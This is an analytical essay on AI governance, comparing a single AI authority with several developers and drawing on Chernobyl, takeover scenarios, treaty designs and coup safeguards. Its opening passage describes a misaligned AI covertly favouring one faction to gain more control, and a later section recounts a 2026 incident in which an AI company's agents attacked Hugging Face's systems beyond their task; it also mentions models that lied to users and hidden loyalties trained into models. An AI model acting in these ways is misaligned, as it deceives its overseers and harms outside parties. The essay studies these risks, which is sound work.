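A misaligned system with longer-term aims might deliberately help one side in a dispute within the authority. Suppose some officials want to restrict the system and others want to give it control of more equipment. The system could offer the second group better arguments and plans, and its members might take over the authority without realising that the system had favoured them.

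Davidson and colleagues note that a coup using deceptively misaligned AI, which hides its real aims until it can act on them, might well succeed for a while, until the AI seized power for itself. They add that people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously misaligned. Hidden misalignment removes that deterrent and gives the plotters false confidence, leaving everyone else to face a political failure, the coup, followed by a technical one, the AI's takeover.

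*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, shows how repairing a technical failure might create a political one. The story is fictional, and its writers say they were trying to predict accurately and were not recommending anything. In it, a company, OpenBrain, finds evidence that its most capable model is misaligned. An employee leaks the evidence, and the government and the company form a joint oversight committee, which must decide whether to keep using the model.

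The scenario has two endings. In one, development races on and misaligned AIs escape all human control. In the other, as AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) recounts, OpenBrain shuts the model down. The government partly nationalises AI, and the oversight committee, which includes OpenBrain's chief executive, ends up with extreme power. The scenario team's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025) calls that concentration of power "less-than-desirable".

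The committee has a good reason to take control, because somebody has to stop the faulty model, but it keeps that power after the emergency ends. A story can show that such a sequence is coherent, but not how likely it is. This story also keeps the two dangers largely separate, since people lose control of the AI in one ending and a few people control it in the other. That is closer to the table's 2% case than to its 50% case.

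### Would better-behaved AI make tyranny easier?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that the risks of AI misalignment and misuse may be anti-correlated. If we learned that a takeover by misaligned AGI was unrealistic, they say, we might have to raise our estimate of the chance that people would misuse AGI catastrophically. A ruler who wants machines to watch, arrest and replace his opponents needs them to follow a plan through many steps, and AI that does not reliably do what he wants would be poorly suited to this. On this view, research that makes AI obedient reduces the risk of an AI takeover but increases the risk that its owner will misuse it.

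This is a strong objection to the claim that the failures cluster, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung defend much of it in their paper on misalignment and misuse. They argue that many current methods of making AI behave as intended plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a model would be too unpredictable to exploit without them. But they treat the trade-off as something to investigate, not as true by definition, and they describe several ways it could fail to hold.

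Technical and political failure could coincide if alignment only partly succeeds. An AI system might obey well enough for somebody to use it in a single catastrophic attack, yet not be safe enough to rule out a takeover by the AI itself. The risks also depend on what the system does when its overseers' goals change. A system with "dynamic" alignment continues to match those goals, so it would serve a new ruler as readily as it served the old government. A system with "static" alignment matches only its overseers' present goals. It might refuse a new ruler, but honest successors could not correct it either if its original goals turned out to be wrong.

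This makes it hard to design an AI that checks its overseers. Safety researchers often want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can change its goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that whoever gains control of a corrigible system can turn it to other ends. An AI that resisted all changes would be safer from usurpers, but more dangerous if its developers had made a mistake. Making AI less able to act on its own doesn't solve the problem, because although it would be less likely to seize power itself, it couldn't refuse to help a person do so.

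They also find that social conditions tend to raise or lower both risks together. Less racing would reduce both, and independent assessments before deployment and liability rules might too. They think choices about who holds the weights are more likely to involve a trade-off. Publishing the weights of a powerful model lets more people misuse it and makes it harder to keep aligned, but letting only a few organisations hold them concentrates power and shuts out independent researchers.

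The two claims are compatible. Suppose half of all possible AI authorities are open and careful, with a 2% chance of each failure and no chance of both. The other half are secretive and rushed, with a 40% chance of each failure and a 12% chance of both, which is less than the 16% expected if the failures were independent. Across all the authorities, the average chance of each failure is 21%, so independence would produce both in about 4.4% of cases, but both happen in 6%. The failures cluster overall even though each makes the other less likely within either kind of authority.

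These figures are invented, and the two failures would be negatively correlated overall if secrecy and haste mattered less. But the figures show what the disagreement is about. An engineer who makes an existing authority's AI more obedient may well be trading one risk for the other, whereas founders raise or lower both risks together when they decide how open and how hurried the authority will be.

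### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 an explosion destroyed Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. The fullest official account of the causes is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), written by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The report also reprints the findings of a 1991 Soviet commission.

Control rods slow a reactor by absorbing neutrons, the particles that keep the chain reaction going. At Chernobyl, each rod had a graphite section beneath the absorbing part. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so when a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the channel and the reaction there sped up. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. Under some conditions, an emergency shutdown would therefore increase the power before reducing it.

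Engineers had seen this effect in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Unit 4 at Chernobyl. The chief designer told the other plants about it and said he would change the design, but he did not. In 1984 his organisation announced that it would limit how many rods operators could raise fully, but it never did. According to the IAEA's group, the matter was apparently forgotten. The Soviet commission thought that proposals made at the time might have prevented the accident.

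The operators' instructions told them to shut the reactor down if the equivalent of fewer than 15 control rods remained in the core, but they believed this rule was about keeping the power evenly spread. Nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown might not work below that level. The computer that calculated the figure was about 50 metres from their desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. On the night of the accident, during a test of the plant's electricity supply, they raised almost all the rods. The shutdown that followed probably helped to destroy the reactor, though the IAEA's group says nobody may ever know for certain what started the power surge.

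Soviet rules should have exposed the flaw earlier. They required designers to list every departure from the safety standards and get permission for it. The designers of Unit 4 listed none, and the supervisory bodies approved their safety report in 1975. The commission later found many departures. Until 1984, one of those bodies, the state committee for nuclear safety, was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. The IAEA's group concluded that Soviet regulation could not withstand the pressure for production.

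The state then misdescribed the accident. In August 1986 Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused it through an improbable series of violations, and they left out the flaw in the rods. The advisory group found this account plausible and repeated much of it in its first report. Foreign analysts then had trouble reproducing the surge from the Soviet data and began to look for another cause. They appear to have been the first to publicly suggest the rods as a cause, and Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987. The group's 1992 report shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design and the wider Soviet nuclear system.

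It still faulted the operators. They had run the test at 200 megawatts when the plan called for 700, and had changed the procedure on the spot although they knew the reactor was not in the intended condition. But several of the actions that the Soviet experts had called violations turned out not to have broken any rule.

At Chernobyl, the technical failure was a shutdown system that could do the opposite of what its users intended, and the political failure was a state that designed the reactor, judged its safety and controlled what people knew about it. Secrecy and pressure for output kept the flaw in place and weakened the regulator, so the case fits well with the idea that both failures can share a cause. It cannot show how often such failures coincide, because Chernobyl is famous as a case where they did. Fukushima and the 737 MAX show that the problem was not only Soviet. But the US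 and Japanese inquiries could publish their findings on a regulator's failures within about two years, while the IAEA's group took six years to correct an account that the Soviet state had shaped.

### Who caught OpenAI's failure?

The response to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows the other half of the argument, in which working institutions deal with a technical failure. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI had linked the attack to its agents. On 20 July, about a week after the attack, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. It told the public the next day.

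METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI risk, also investigated, and published reports on 26 August alongside OpenAI's own. METR examined the agents' reasoning and judged that they had mainly been trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, and in November the European Commission sent OpenAI further questions about escaped agents.

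These bodies had different powers and reasons to act. Hugging Face wanted to protect its own systems, METR and Redwood could interpret the agents' behaviour, and the senator and the Commission could demand answers that OpenAI might not volunteer. But all of them needed OpenAI's cooperation at some point, because it held the records of what its agents had done. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face would still have known it had been attacked, but outsiders would have found it much harder to identify the attacker. OpenAI has since made METR one of its outside assessors, which should improve METR's access but also gives METR an interest in staying on good terms with the company.

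Dishonest leaders of a national project could have interrupted this sequence at several points. The government could have classified the records, asked the victim to keep quiet on national security grounds and chosen the investigators itself. It would have had more trouble preventing the discovery, because the agents had attacked an organisation it did not control.

The world learned about Chernobyl in a similar way. On 28 April 1986 workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation that had not come from their own reactor, and that evening the Soviet government announced the accident. If an authority's AI attacked only the authority's own systems, or gave its leaders bad advice, outsiders would get no such warning.

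## When would one authority still be safer than several?

Independent organisations are good at catching failures. Hugging Face, for example, could report the attack on its systems because OpenAI did not control the company. But if independent organisations can also build dangerous AI, each of them is one more place where a failure can start. The case for a single authority is strongest when one mistaken decision by anyone would do irreversible harm to everyone.

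### The most optimistic actor decides

Suppose five developers each have a model that would help people defend their computers but would help attackers more. All five care only about the public good, and each will publish its model's weights if it estimates that the benefits exceed the harm. Four decide against it, but the fifth is too optimistic and publishes, so everybody has the model. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even when nobody is selfish or biased, because people's estimates differ and the most optimistic person can act alone.

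In the model, each developer's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, the action is harmful, but a single developer has a 15.9% chance of judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one of N developers makes this mistake is 1 − 0.841ᴺ, which is 29% for two developers, about 50% for four and 58% for five.

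One central decision-maker with the same judgement would make the mistake only 15.9% of the time. A majority vote among the five would make it 3.1% of the time, because at least three of them would have to be wrong at once. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a better argument for deciding together than for letting one person decide. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that the tallest person in the group always decides. That rule would remove the group's bias towards acting, but nothing would protect the group from the tallest person's mistakes.

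People can also avoid the curse without any authority. In mid-1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms, and the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 agreed on guidelines. Someone who knows about the curse can also require a higher estimate before acting. In one version of the model, four people do best if each acts only when their estimate is above 1. For an action whose true value is −1, this cuts the chance that somebody goes ahead from 50% to about 9%. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the curse affects only naive actors and that many people mistake it for a flaw in collective action itself.

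AI developers will find these remedies harder to use. They keep their research secret, and because a company that waits may lose business, its judgement is biased towards going ahead. Even a vote among developers could be skewed because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, people who thought an action was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to do it. Someone who thinks frontier AI is too dangerous to build is unlikely to run a frontier laboratory, and so would have no vote. National laws may not help either, since the most optimistic country can still go ahead. This is a good reason for an international authority, but a weaker one for a national authority.

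*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support discouraging people from acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from dissenters whom institutions tried to suppress. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret US documents about the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that other pressures to conform may have been too strong in the past. The objection is also weaker for AI. Society survived the mistakes of earlier dissenters, so their record is weak evidence about actions that society might not survive. An authority could also forbid anyone to train a dangerous model alone while still protecting employees who leak evidence of wrongdoing.

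### When everyone must agree

A rule that everyone must agree has the opposite fault. If five people can each veto a beneficial action with a true value of +1, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly do so. An organisation therefore has to choose whether it would rather risk allowing harmful actions or blocking beneficial ones.

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compare two extreme ways of making that choice. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, while in a "polyarchy", one reviewer's approval is enough. Suppose two independent reviewers each approve 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. A hierarchy then approves 81% of good projects and 4% of bad ones, while a polyarchy approves 99% of good projects and 36% of bad ones. If one project in ten is bad, the hierarchy does better when the harm from a bad project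 is more than about five times the benefit of a good one. The harm from a dangerous frontier model could easily be far greater than that, but the harm from a bad app probably would not be.

This supports central control over only the most dangerous models, with several reviewers inside the central authority. A merged body whose director decides alone would approve 20% of the bad projects, and is neither a hierarchy nor a polyarchy in this sense.

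Much would depend on how good that director was. Sah and Stiglitz's *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986) analyses what happens over time when managers appoint later managers. They find that the quality of managers varies more in a centralised system, partly because a very capable leader can do more good there. By the same reasoning, a poor leader can do more harm. A central authority might be excellent for ten years and bad for the next ten, so its average quality is a poor guide to how safe it is.

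### How much risk of a power grab would cancel the benefit?

Having fewer developers lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe, but centralising may raise the risk of a power grab. Three independent developers with a 10% risk each avoid a catastrophe 72.9% of the time, as in the earlier example, while a single developer with the same risk avoids one 90% of the time. If g is the chance that centralising leads to a power grab, and the two disasters are independent, the single project avoids both with probability 0.9 × (1 − g). It is safer than the three developers as long as:

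g < 1 − 0.729/0.9 = 19%

The 19% is also the chance that at least one of the two extra developers would have caused a catastrophe (1 − 0.9²). Centralising is therefore worthwhile in this example if it adds less risk than those two developers would have.

The example treats a power grab as equally bad as an AI catastrophe and assumes that three separate developers could not produce one. All the figures are illustrative, and other assumptions move the break-even point a long way:

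| Assumption | Three developers avoid disaster | One project avoids an AI catastrophe | Break-even chance of a power grab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer has a 10% risk | 72.9% | 90% | 19% |
| Racing raises the three developers' risk to 15% each | 61.4% | 90% | 32% |
| A mistake shared by all its teams raises the single project's risk to 15% | 72.9% | 85% | 14% |
| The three developers also carry a 5% risk of a power grab | 69.3% | 90% | 23% |
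| A fifth of the three developers' failures have a common cause | 76.3% | 90% | 15% |
| Every developer has a 2% risk | 94.1% | 98% | 4% |
| Every developer has a 30% risk | 34.3% | 70% | 51% |

The last two rows have the greatest effect. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe should reject a single project over even a small risk of tyranny, while someone who thinks each developer has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe could accept one with about a 50% chance of a power grab.

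How bad a power grab would be also matters. If it did half as much harm as an AI catastrophe, the break-even point in the first row would double to 38%. Centralising is favoured by the fact that people have overthrown dictators, whereas extinction is permanent. If Caplan is right that a world dictatorship could last a thousand years, the difference in harm is smaller.

Good regulation could remove the advantage of a single project. Three developers with a risk of about 3.5% each are together as safe as one with a risk of 10%. A single project could also lose its advantage by taking the risk repeatedly. If it trained three generations of models, with a fresh 10% risk each time, its total risk would be 27.1%, the same as that of three companies that each took the risk once. Supporters of centralising therefore have to show that it would reduce the number of times the risk is taken, as well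 as the number of organisations taking it.

### One Western project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note, compares a single project with several on racing, theft and the concentration of power. Forethought expects a single project to reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project might still compete and regulators could restrain separate companies. Rivals also have reasons to examine each other's systems and publish safety research, which Forethought calls a race to the top.

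The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western computing power could give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and bureaucracy and less innovation might slow a merged American project. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause, however long its lead.

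A single project's model weights would probably be harder to steal because it would have more money and closer government protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, so attacks might be more serious and come sooner. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Forethought thinks centralising is more likely to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and a strong motive to steal the weights.

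Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best AI to the public, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to expose wrongdoing. It would also work more closely with the US government, because the president would be dealing with one project instead of several. The founders could let other companies sell services based on the project's models and build in checks and balances. But a government could reverse these policies, whereas a company with rivals has to sell good products to survive.

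Forethought's firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. Its best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad" because of the concentration of power, and it lists ways in which this could be wrong:

- Only a single project might be able to protect its weights well enough.
- Regulators might fail to restrain racing between private companies.
- China might not speed up as much as the United States does, so the American lead would grow.
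- Somebody might design a single project that reliably shares its AI and resists coups.
- An AI takeover or the spread of devastating weapons might be so likely, or so bad, that these risks outweigh the concentration of power.
- A good single project might be politically achievable when good regulation of several is not.
- Centralisation might happen anyway, in which case people should work on making it go well.

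Forethought's researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which is lower than many others' estimates, and they had not modelled how the different risks trade off. They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement is larger than the difference between the two arrangements. Their best guess is therefore useful mainly for identifying what still needs to be found out.

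### Can one good developer make up for a bad one?

A critic who commented on Forethought's note thought it had missed an important argument for centralising, which is that each attempt to build AGI is a gamble, so more projects mean more gambles even if nobody is racing. The critic also thought destroying is easier than protecting, so if one project builds a safe system and another builds a dangerous one three months later, the safe one may not be able to prevent a disaster.

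The critic applied the same reasoning to theft. If thieves have a 50% chance of robbing one central project, splitting it among three companies might reduce their chance against each to 33%, because each is a less attractive target. They would still have a 70% chance of robbing at least one (1 − 0.67³). The critic admitted inventing these numbers. Splitting the project would reduce the overall risk of theft only if the thieves' chance against each company fell below about 21%.

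One of the note's authors replied that a single responsible developer could change what all the others do. It might find and share a reliable way to align powerful AI, prove that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power, or show that careful development can be profitable. The author would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. With five projects, some safe systems would certainly exist, but three projects would have no solution. The better option depends on whether the safe systems could protect people from the other three projects.

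The critic gave these achievements a 75%, 30% and 20% chance respectively of substantially changing the risk if they happened. Companies might also refuse to share a method that gave them a commercial advantage. The author thought good examples would matter more for the next few years, but that this could reverse once superhuman AI could design world-ending weapons.

By 2025, both the critic and the author had changed their views a little, after several companies released models that lied to users, and customers kept using them. The critic took this as modest evidence that customers would not force companies to be careful. The author agreed and had become more worried about racing, but doubted that a typical government project would do much better. They disagreed much less than the choice between "centralised" and "decentralised" suggests, because the author still thought that two projects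 were probably better than one, but that two were probably also better than six.

### Coalition, halt or dispersal

The philosopher William MacAskill has since tentatively endorsed a single project run by a coalition of democracies. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he argues that most of the benefit comes from two features. The project should have at least a temporary monopoly on AGI, so that it can slow down during an intelligence explosion, when even a few months' pause could be very valuable. It should also prevent the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

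He prefers a coalition to a project run by the United States alone because each member would fear domination by the others and demand checks. Few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so relying on the typical leader in a group is safer than relying on any one of them. But under his plan, the "Intelsat for AGI", the United States has 52% of the votes, so well-meaning members could block it only on the major decisions that need their consent.

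MacAskill expects the coalition to race less than regulated private companies would and to guard its weights better, but also to innovate less and concentrate more power. He prefers it to a project led by the United Nations mainly because it is more feasible and gives less to authoritarian states, though it would be less legitimate and less likely to include China. He still worries about bureaucracy and poor decisions. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* adds that private development may not last, since a government would probably take over the first private AGI project hastily and without other countries. Forethought's 2024 note treated a takeover as less certain, because a government can direct companies through contracts and laws without merging them.

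The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work, holds that nobody should build superintelligence until it is safe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that no regulator or international project knows how to align such a system, so changing who builds it does not solve the problem. They estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would catch up within a couple of years.

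Their draft treaty would therefore centralise enforcement. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a council, initially of the United States and China, that would govern by unanimous agreement and oversee a technical body. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold and less than DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Countries could sanction violators and, as a last resort, use military force against them.

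The treaty would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a developer would need only 1/243 as much, and limits on large data centres would no longer be enough. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative. The technical body would decide which research was too dangerous to allow, so a mistaken theory of danger could become official worldwide.

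Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse this monitoring, but think the present course is more likely to lead to tyranny. They expect that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, between one and ten people would control it. In an earlier comparison, Barnett and Scher rated the risk of a bad, permanent political order as medium under a halt and high under a US national project. Someone who fears concentrated power might therefore still support a central body that forbids superintelligence and has none of its own.

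Other writers want to spread AI's benefits and abilities widely, and Leicht groups several of their proposals together in *The New AI Policy Frontier*. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine favour AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, so that ordinary people keep their economic and political power. Séb Krier and others want to update democratic institutions so that citizens keep a say. Leicht finds these ideas promising but agrees with critics that they are not a plan for preventing catastrophe in the way reliable alignment would be. But he argues that many catastrophes would involve institutions breaking down along the way, so strong institutions are good preparation even for dangers nobody has foreseen.

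Leicht also doubts that companies will cooperate. Teams of humans and chess programs outplayed programs alone for only a short time, and firms may likewise find that people slow their AI down. Governments will be reluctant to give up control of a technology they consider vital to security.

MIRI rejects the related idea of relying on better defences. Scher and colleagues think some weapons, possibly including biological ones, will always be easier to use than to stop. Even where defence eventually wins, as it might in computer security, attackers could get the new tools before everyone has fixed their systems. Dispersal is therefore most attractive if AI helps defenders at least as quickly as it helps attackers.

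### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of how likely misalignment is. MIRI regards catastrophe as the likely result of building superintelligence with present methods. If each project independently had a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, a single project would avoid one 10% of the time and three projects 0.1% of the time. One project would be safer than three, but the sensible choice would be to build nothing. Forethought's researchers assumed a risk of less than 10% in 2024. At that level, the danger of a power grab can decide whether one project or several would be safer. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% risk of extinction would justify a halt, so the two groups would still disagree about what to do if they agreed on that figure.

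They also disagree about whether governments can regulate a race between private companies. Forethought considered this quite feasible in 2024, while its critic thought that any rules strict enough to work would amount to centralisation. Events in 2026 partly support both views. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to search its own records, as supporters of a race to the top would hope. But the companies' promises to the White House are voluntary, and no regulator has yet shown that it can make several frontier developers slow down together.

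If regulation failed, that alone would not show that a single project was better. Forethought notes that good versions of both arrangements depend on the same US government, and a government too weak or too friendly with industry to restrain five companies might also run one project badly. The argument for centralising is stronger if regulation fails because of a problem that a single project would solve, such as having too few skilled inspectors to watch several sites at once.

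## Which designs make these failures less likely, and at what cost?

Forethought's researchers think the difference between a good authority and a bad one is larger than the difference between having one project and having several. If they are right, the founders' most important choices are about the authority's design. Every safeguard slows the authority down, costs money or brings more people into contact with dangerous models. Many safeguards also work only as long as the authority's leaders tolerate them.

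### Separate the builder, the rule-maker and the auditor

The simplest design has one body train the models, another write the safety rules, and a third check whether the models meet them. The third body has no release deadline, so it has less reason to overlook a flaw. This separation deals with the conflict of interest that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission.

The separation between the three bodies is weak if one minister appoints all their heads and sets their budgets. A legislature could instead choose the auditor itself and fund it for several years at a time. Each body also needs its own experts, who are scarce, and an auditor that builds nothing may fall behind the people it checks in technical skill.

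The auditor also needs some power over what the builder does with its findings. The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which is outside the Department of Energy, oversees the department's nuclear weapons plants. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the department must give the board access and respond to its recommendations, but does not have to accept them. Such a board can embarrass the builder but cannot stop it. The builder cannot abolish a separate auditor set up by law, but a government with a legislative majority can.

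### Safeguards inside a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a stronger board for a US government project. Congress would give it the legal power to forbid training a large new model or using a finished one inside the project. Its members would be civilian experts, and the government could appoint them as it appoints members of the nuclear weapons board. The president nominates up to five people to that board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party.

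The board would vote before and after a model's pre-training, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model got access to new systems or data. Each time, the engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the model is safe for its next use. Approval would need a supermajority.

That rule makes the approval of dangerous models less likely but the rejection of safe ones more likely. Suppose each member of a five-member board misjudges a model 20% of the time, independently of the others. A simple majority would approve a dangerous model about 6% of the time and reject a safe one equally often. Requiring four votes for approval would lower the first figure to 0.7% but raise the second to 26%. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that delays are likely, because engineers may be able to train very advanced models before anybody knows how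 to write a convincing safety case for them.

Anyone on the technical teams, however junior, could also halt a training run by contacting a duty officer, who would have no dealings with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision. Toyota similarly lets any worker on a production line stop it by pulling a cord. A saboteur could abuse the power to halt training, but Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the need for senior approval after about an hour would limit the damage.

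For less urgent disagreements, Hastings-Woodhouse wants a dissent channel that settles disputes. Many agencies let staff report concerns, but their leaders can read a report and do nothing. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a panel of three people, ideally from outside the dissenter's chain of command, reviews the case, and the dissenter can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse would add a representative to speak for the dissenter, who could then stay anonymous. This would make it harder for a director to shut out an unwelcome view, but it would take some staff time and increase the risk of leaks.

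Another team would estimate the probability of each kind of catastrophe whenever a model reached one of the board's votes, but would not help decide how to respond. People who have to meet a deadline may be tempted to lower their estimate of the danger. A 1983 National Research Council report, mainly about hazardous chemicals, also called for a clear distinction between assessing risks and managing them. But it did not recommend separate staffs, because they might communicate less. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes justify separate staffs that meet often. Since nobody has a reliable method for forecasting AI catastrophes, the team's figures could still look more precise than they are.

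Each approach to safety would have its own team, to guard against a mistaken theory becoming official. The teams would compare results regularly and could merge if one approach looked especially promising. Merging would save money, but it could end work on a better idea because of a run of lucky results.

The director could cancel most of these arrangements with a memo. Only Congress could repeal the board's powers, but a president might still remove its members. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, years before his term was due to end. Hastings-Woodhouse excludes concentration of power from her paper, so her design mainly defends against accidents and honest error.

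### Divide the votes and the keys

William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", published by Forethought, proposes a design meant to restrain the most powerful member of a coalition. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are included for their role in making advanced chips. The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would share 10%, and other investors could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could own shares but not vote.

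The United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as what aims to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so at least five other founders would have to agree with the United States. MacAskill's draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes.

The difference could be decisive, depending on how the project counts votes. Before anyone bought any of the 23%, the United States would own 52 of the 77 points already allocated, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The same could happen later if companies bought most of the 23%. Under the draft treaty, the United States could then make even major decisions alone unless the treaty fixed its share at 52% of all votes. The requirement for other founders' consent would prevent this.

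Physical controls would back up the votes. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut them down. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and split the key among the founders, at least two-thirds of whom would have to agree to unlock the weights. Cryptographers have known how to split a key like this since 1979. Just as two points determine a straight line, six points can determine a more complicated curve. Each founder would hold one point, so any six of the nine could recover the key, while five would learn nothing about it.

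If the United States decided to take the project for itself soon after AGI was built, its troops could occupy the data centres on its territory within hours. The other founders would then use their switches and refuse to unlock the weights. If both measures worked, the United States would have half the chips, most of the engineers and no model. Training a new one on half the chips would take about twice as long, giving the others months to negotiate, prepare their defences or cut off chipmaking supplies.

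A model's weights have to be unlocked inside the chips while it is running. Soldiers who seized a working data centre might copy them before anyone shut the centre down. The United States would control ordinary decisions, and the draft treaty does not list choosing guards or maintaining the switches as major ones, so it could also prepare in advance. A defecting majority would probably tamper with the switches before it broke any rule openly. The founders would need the right to send their own engineers to inspect their switches on American soil.

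The same controls could hurt an honest project. If any founder could shut it down alone, and each had a 2% chance a year of doing so by mistake or to extract a concession, the chance of at least one unjustified shutdown would be about 17% a year. Requiring several founders to agree would lower that risk but slow an emergency stop. Giving more countries access would also give spies more targets, and MacAskill lists weaker information security among the drawbacks of an international project. In return, the founders would get a safeguard that the majority could not vote to remove.

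### Powers that expire

A time limit on the authority's powers helps both when a mistaken theory becomes official and when a bad director succeeds a good one. The powers expire on a set date unless someone outside the authority renews them, so opponents do not have to assemble a majority to repeal them. But a time limit makes it harder for the authority to plan for the long term, and staff may not want a job that could soon disappear.

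Legislatures can renew expiring powers out of habit. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress widened the government's surveillance powers and set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in March 2020. A sunset clause is also a poor fit for a ban. An accidental lapse in surveillance powers gives people back some privacy, but developers may start dangerous training if the ban on it expires by accident.

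For this reason, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies when governments should relax a limit on the computing power used to train AI. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties he reviews says what would count as success and so end the treaty altogether. Their exit clauses are mostly for countries that want to leave before the goal has been met. He judges the main options as follows:

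| Condition for leaving or relaxing the limit | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

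People could also manipulate these conditions. Developers who expected the limit to end on a fixed date could spend the final year preparing to race, and someone who wanted the limit to stay could cause an incident on purpose. A council of experts could judge progress more accurately, but governments may not want experts to overrule them on how much risk to accept.

Finke recommends that the agreement last five years. In that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Members could therefore respond before a rival outside the agreement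 overtook them. But letting the agreement end by default is risky, because a disagreement about safety could remove the limit even if the danger had grown.

MacAskill's treaty would also be temporary. Its members would replace it with a permanent one no later than five years after building AGI or 2045, whichever came first. The original Intelsat is an encouraging precedent. Its interim agreements of 1964 gave the United States about 61% of the shares, and the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 reduced American control. But a communications satellite could not help its owner dominate the other members. Five years after AGI, the United States might no longer need anything from its partners. Finke counts the time to renegotiation from when governments sign, while they still need each other, which makes renegotiation more credible.

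### Measures against coups

A leader could follow all these procedures and still train the authority's AI to obey him personally. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to obey the law, to refuse to help anyone build secret loyalties into AI, and to alert outsiders to a suspected coup. They suggest that orders to large groups of military AI systems should either pass through many human officers or need several people's approval, perhaps with a court able to veto them.

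Some of the technical measures that Davidson and colleagues propose would make secret tampering harder. One team would write the rules for a model's behaviour, another would turn them into training data, and a third would train the model, so that nobody controlled every stage. Engineers would also compute a fingerprint, a short code derived from the finished weights, and store copies in several places. If anyone altered the weights later, the code would no longer match. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty added during training, so auditors would also need to see the training data. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams with access to the training data found a model's hidden aim, while a team that could only question the model did not.

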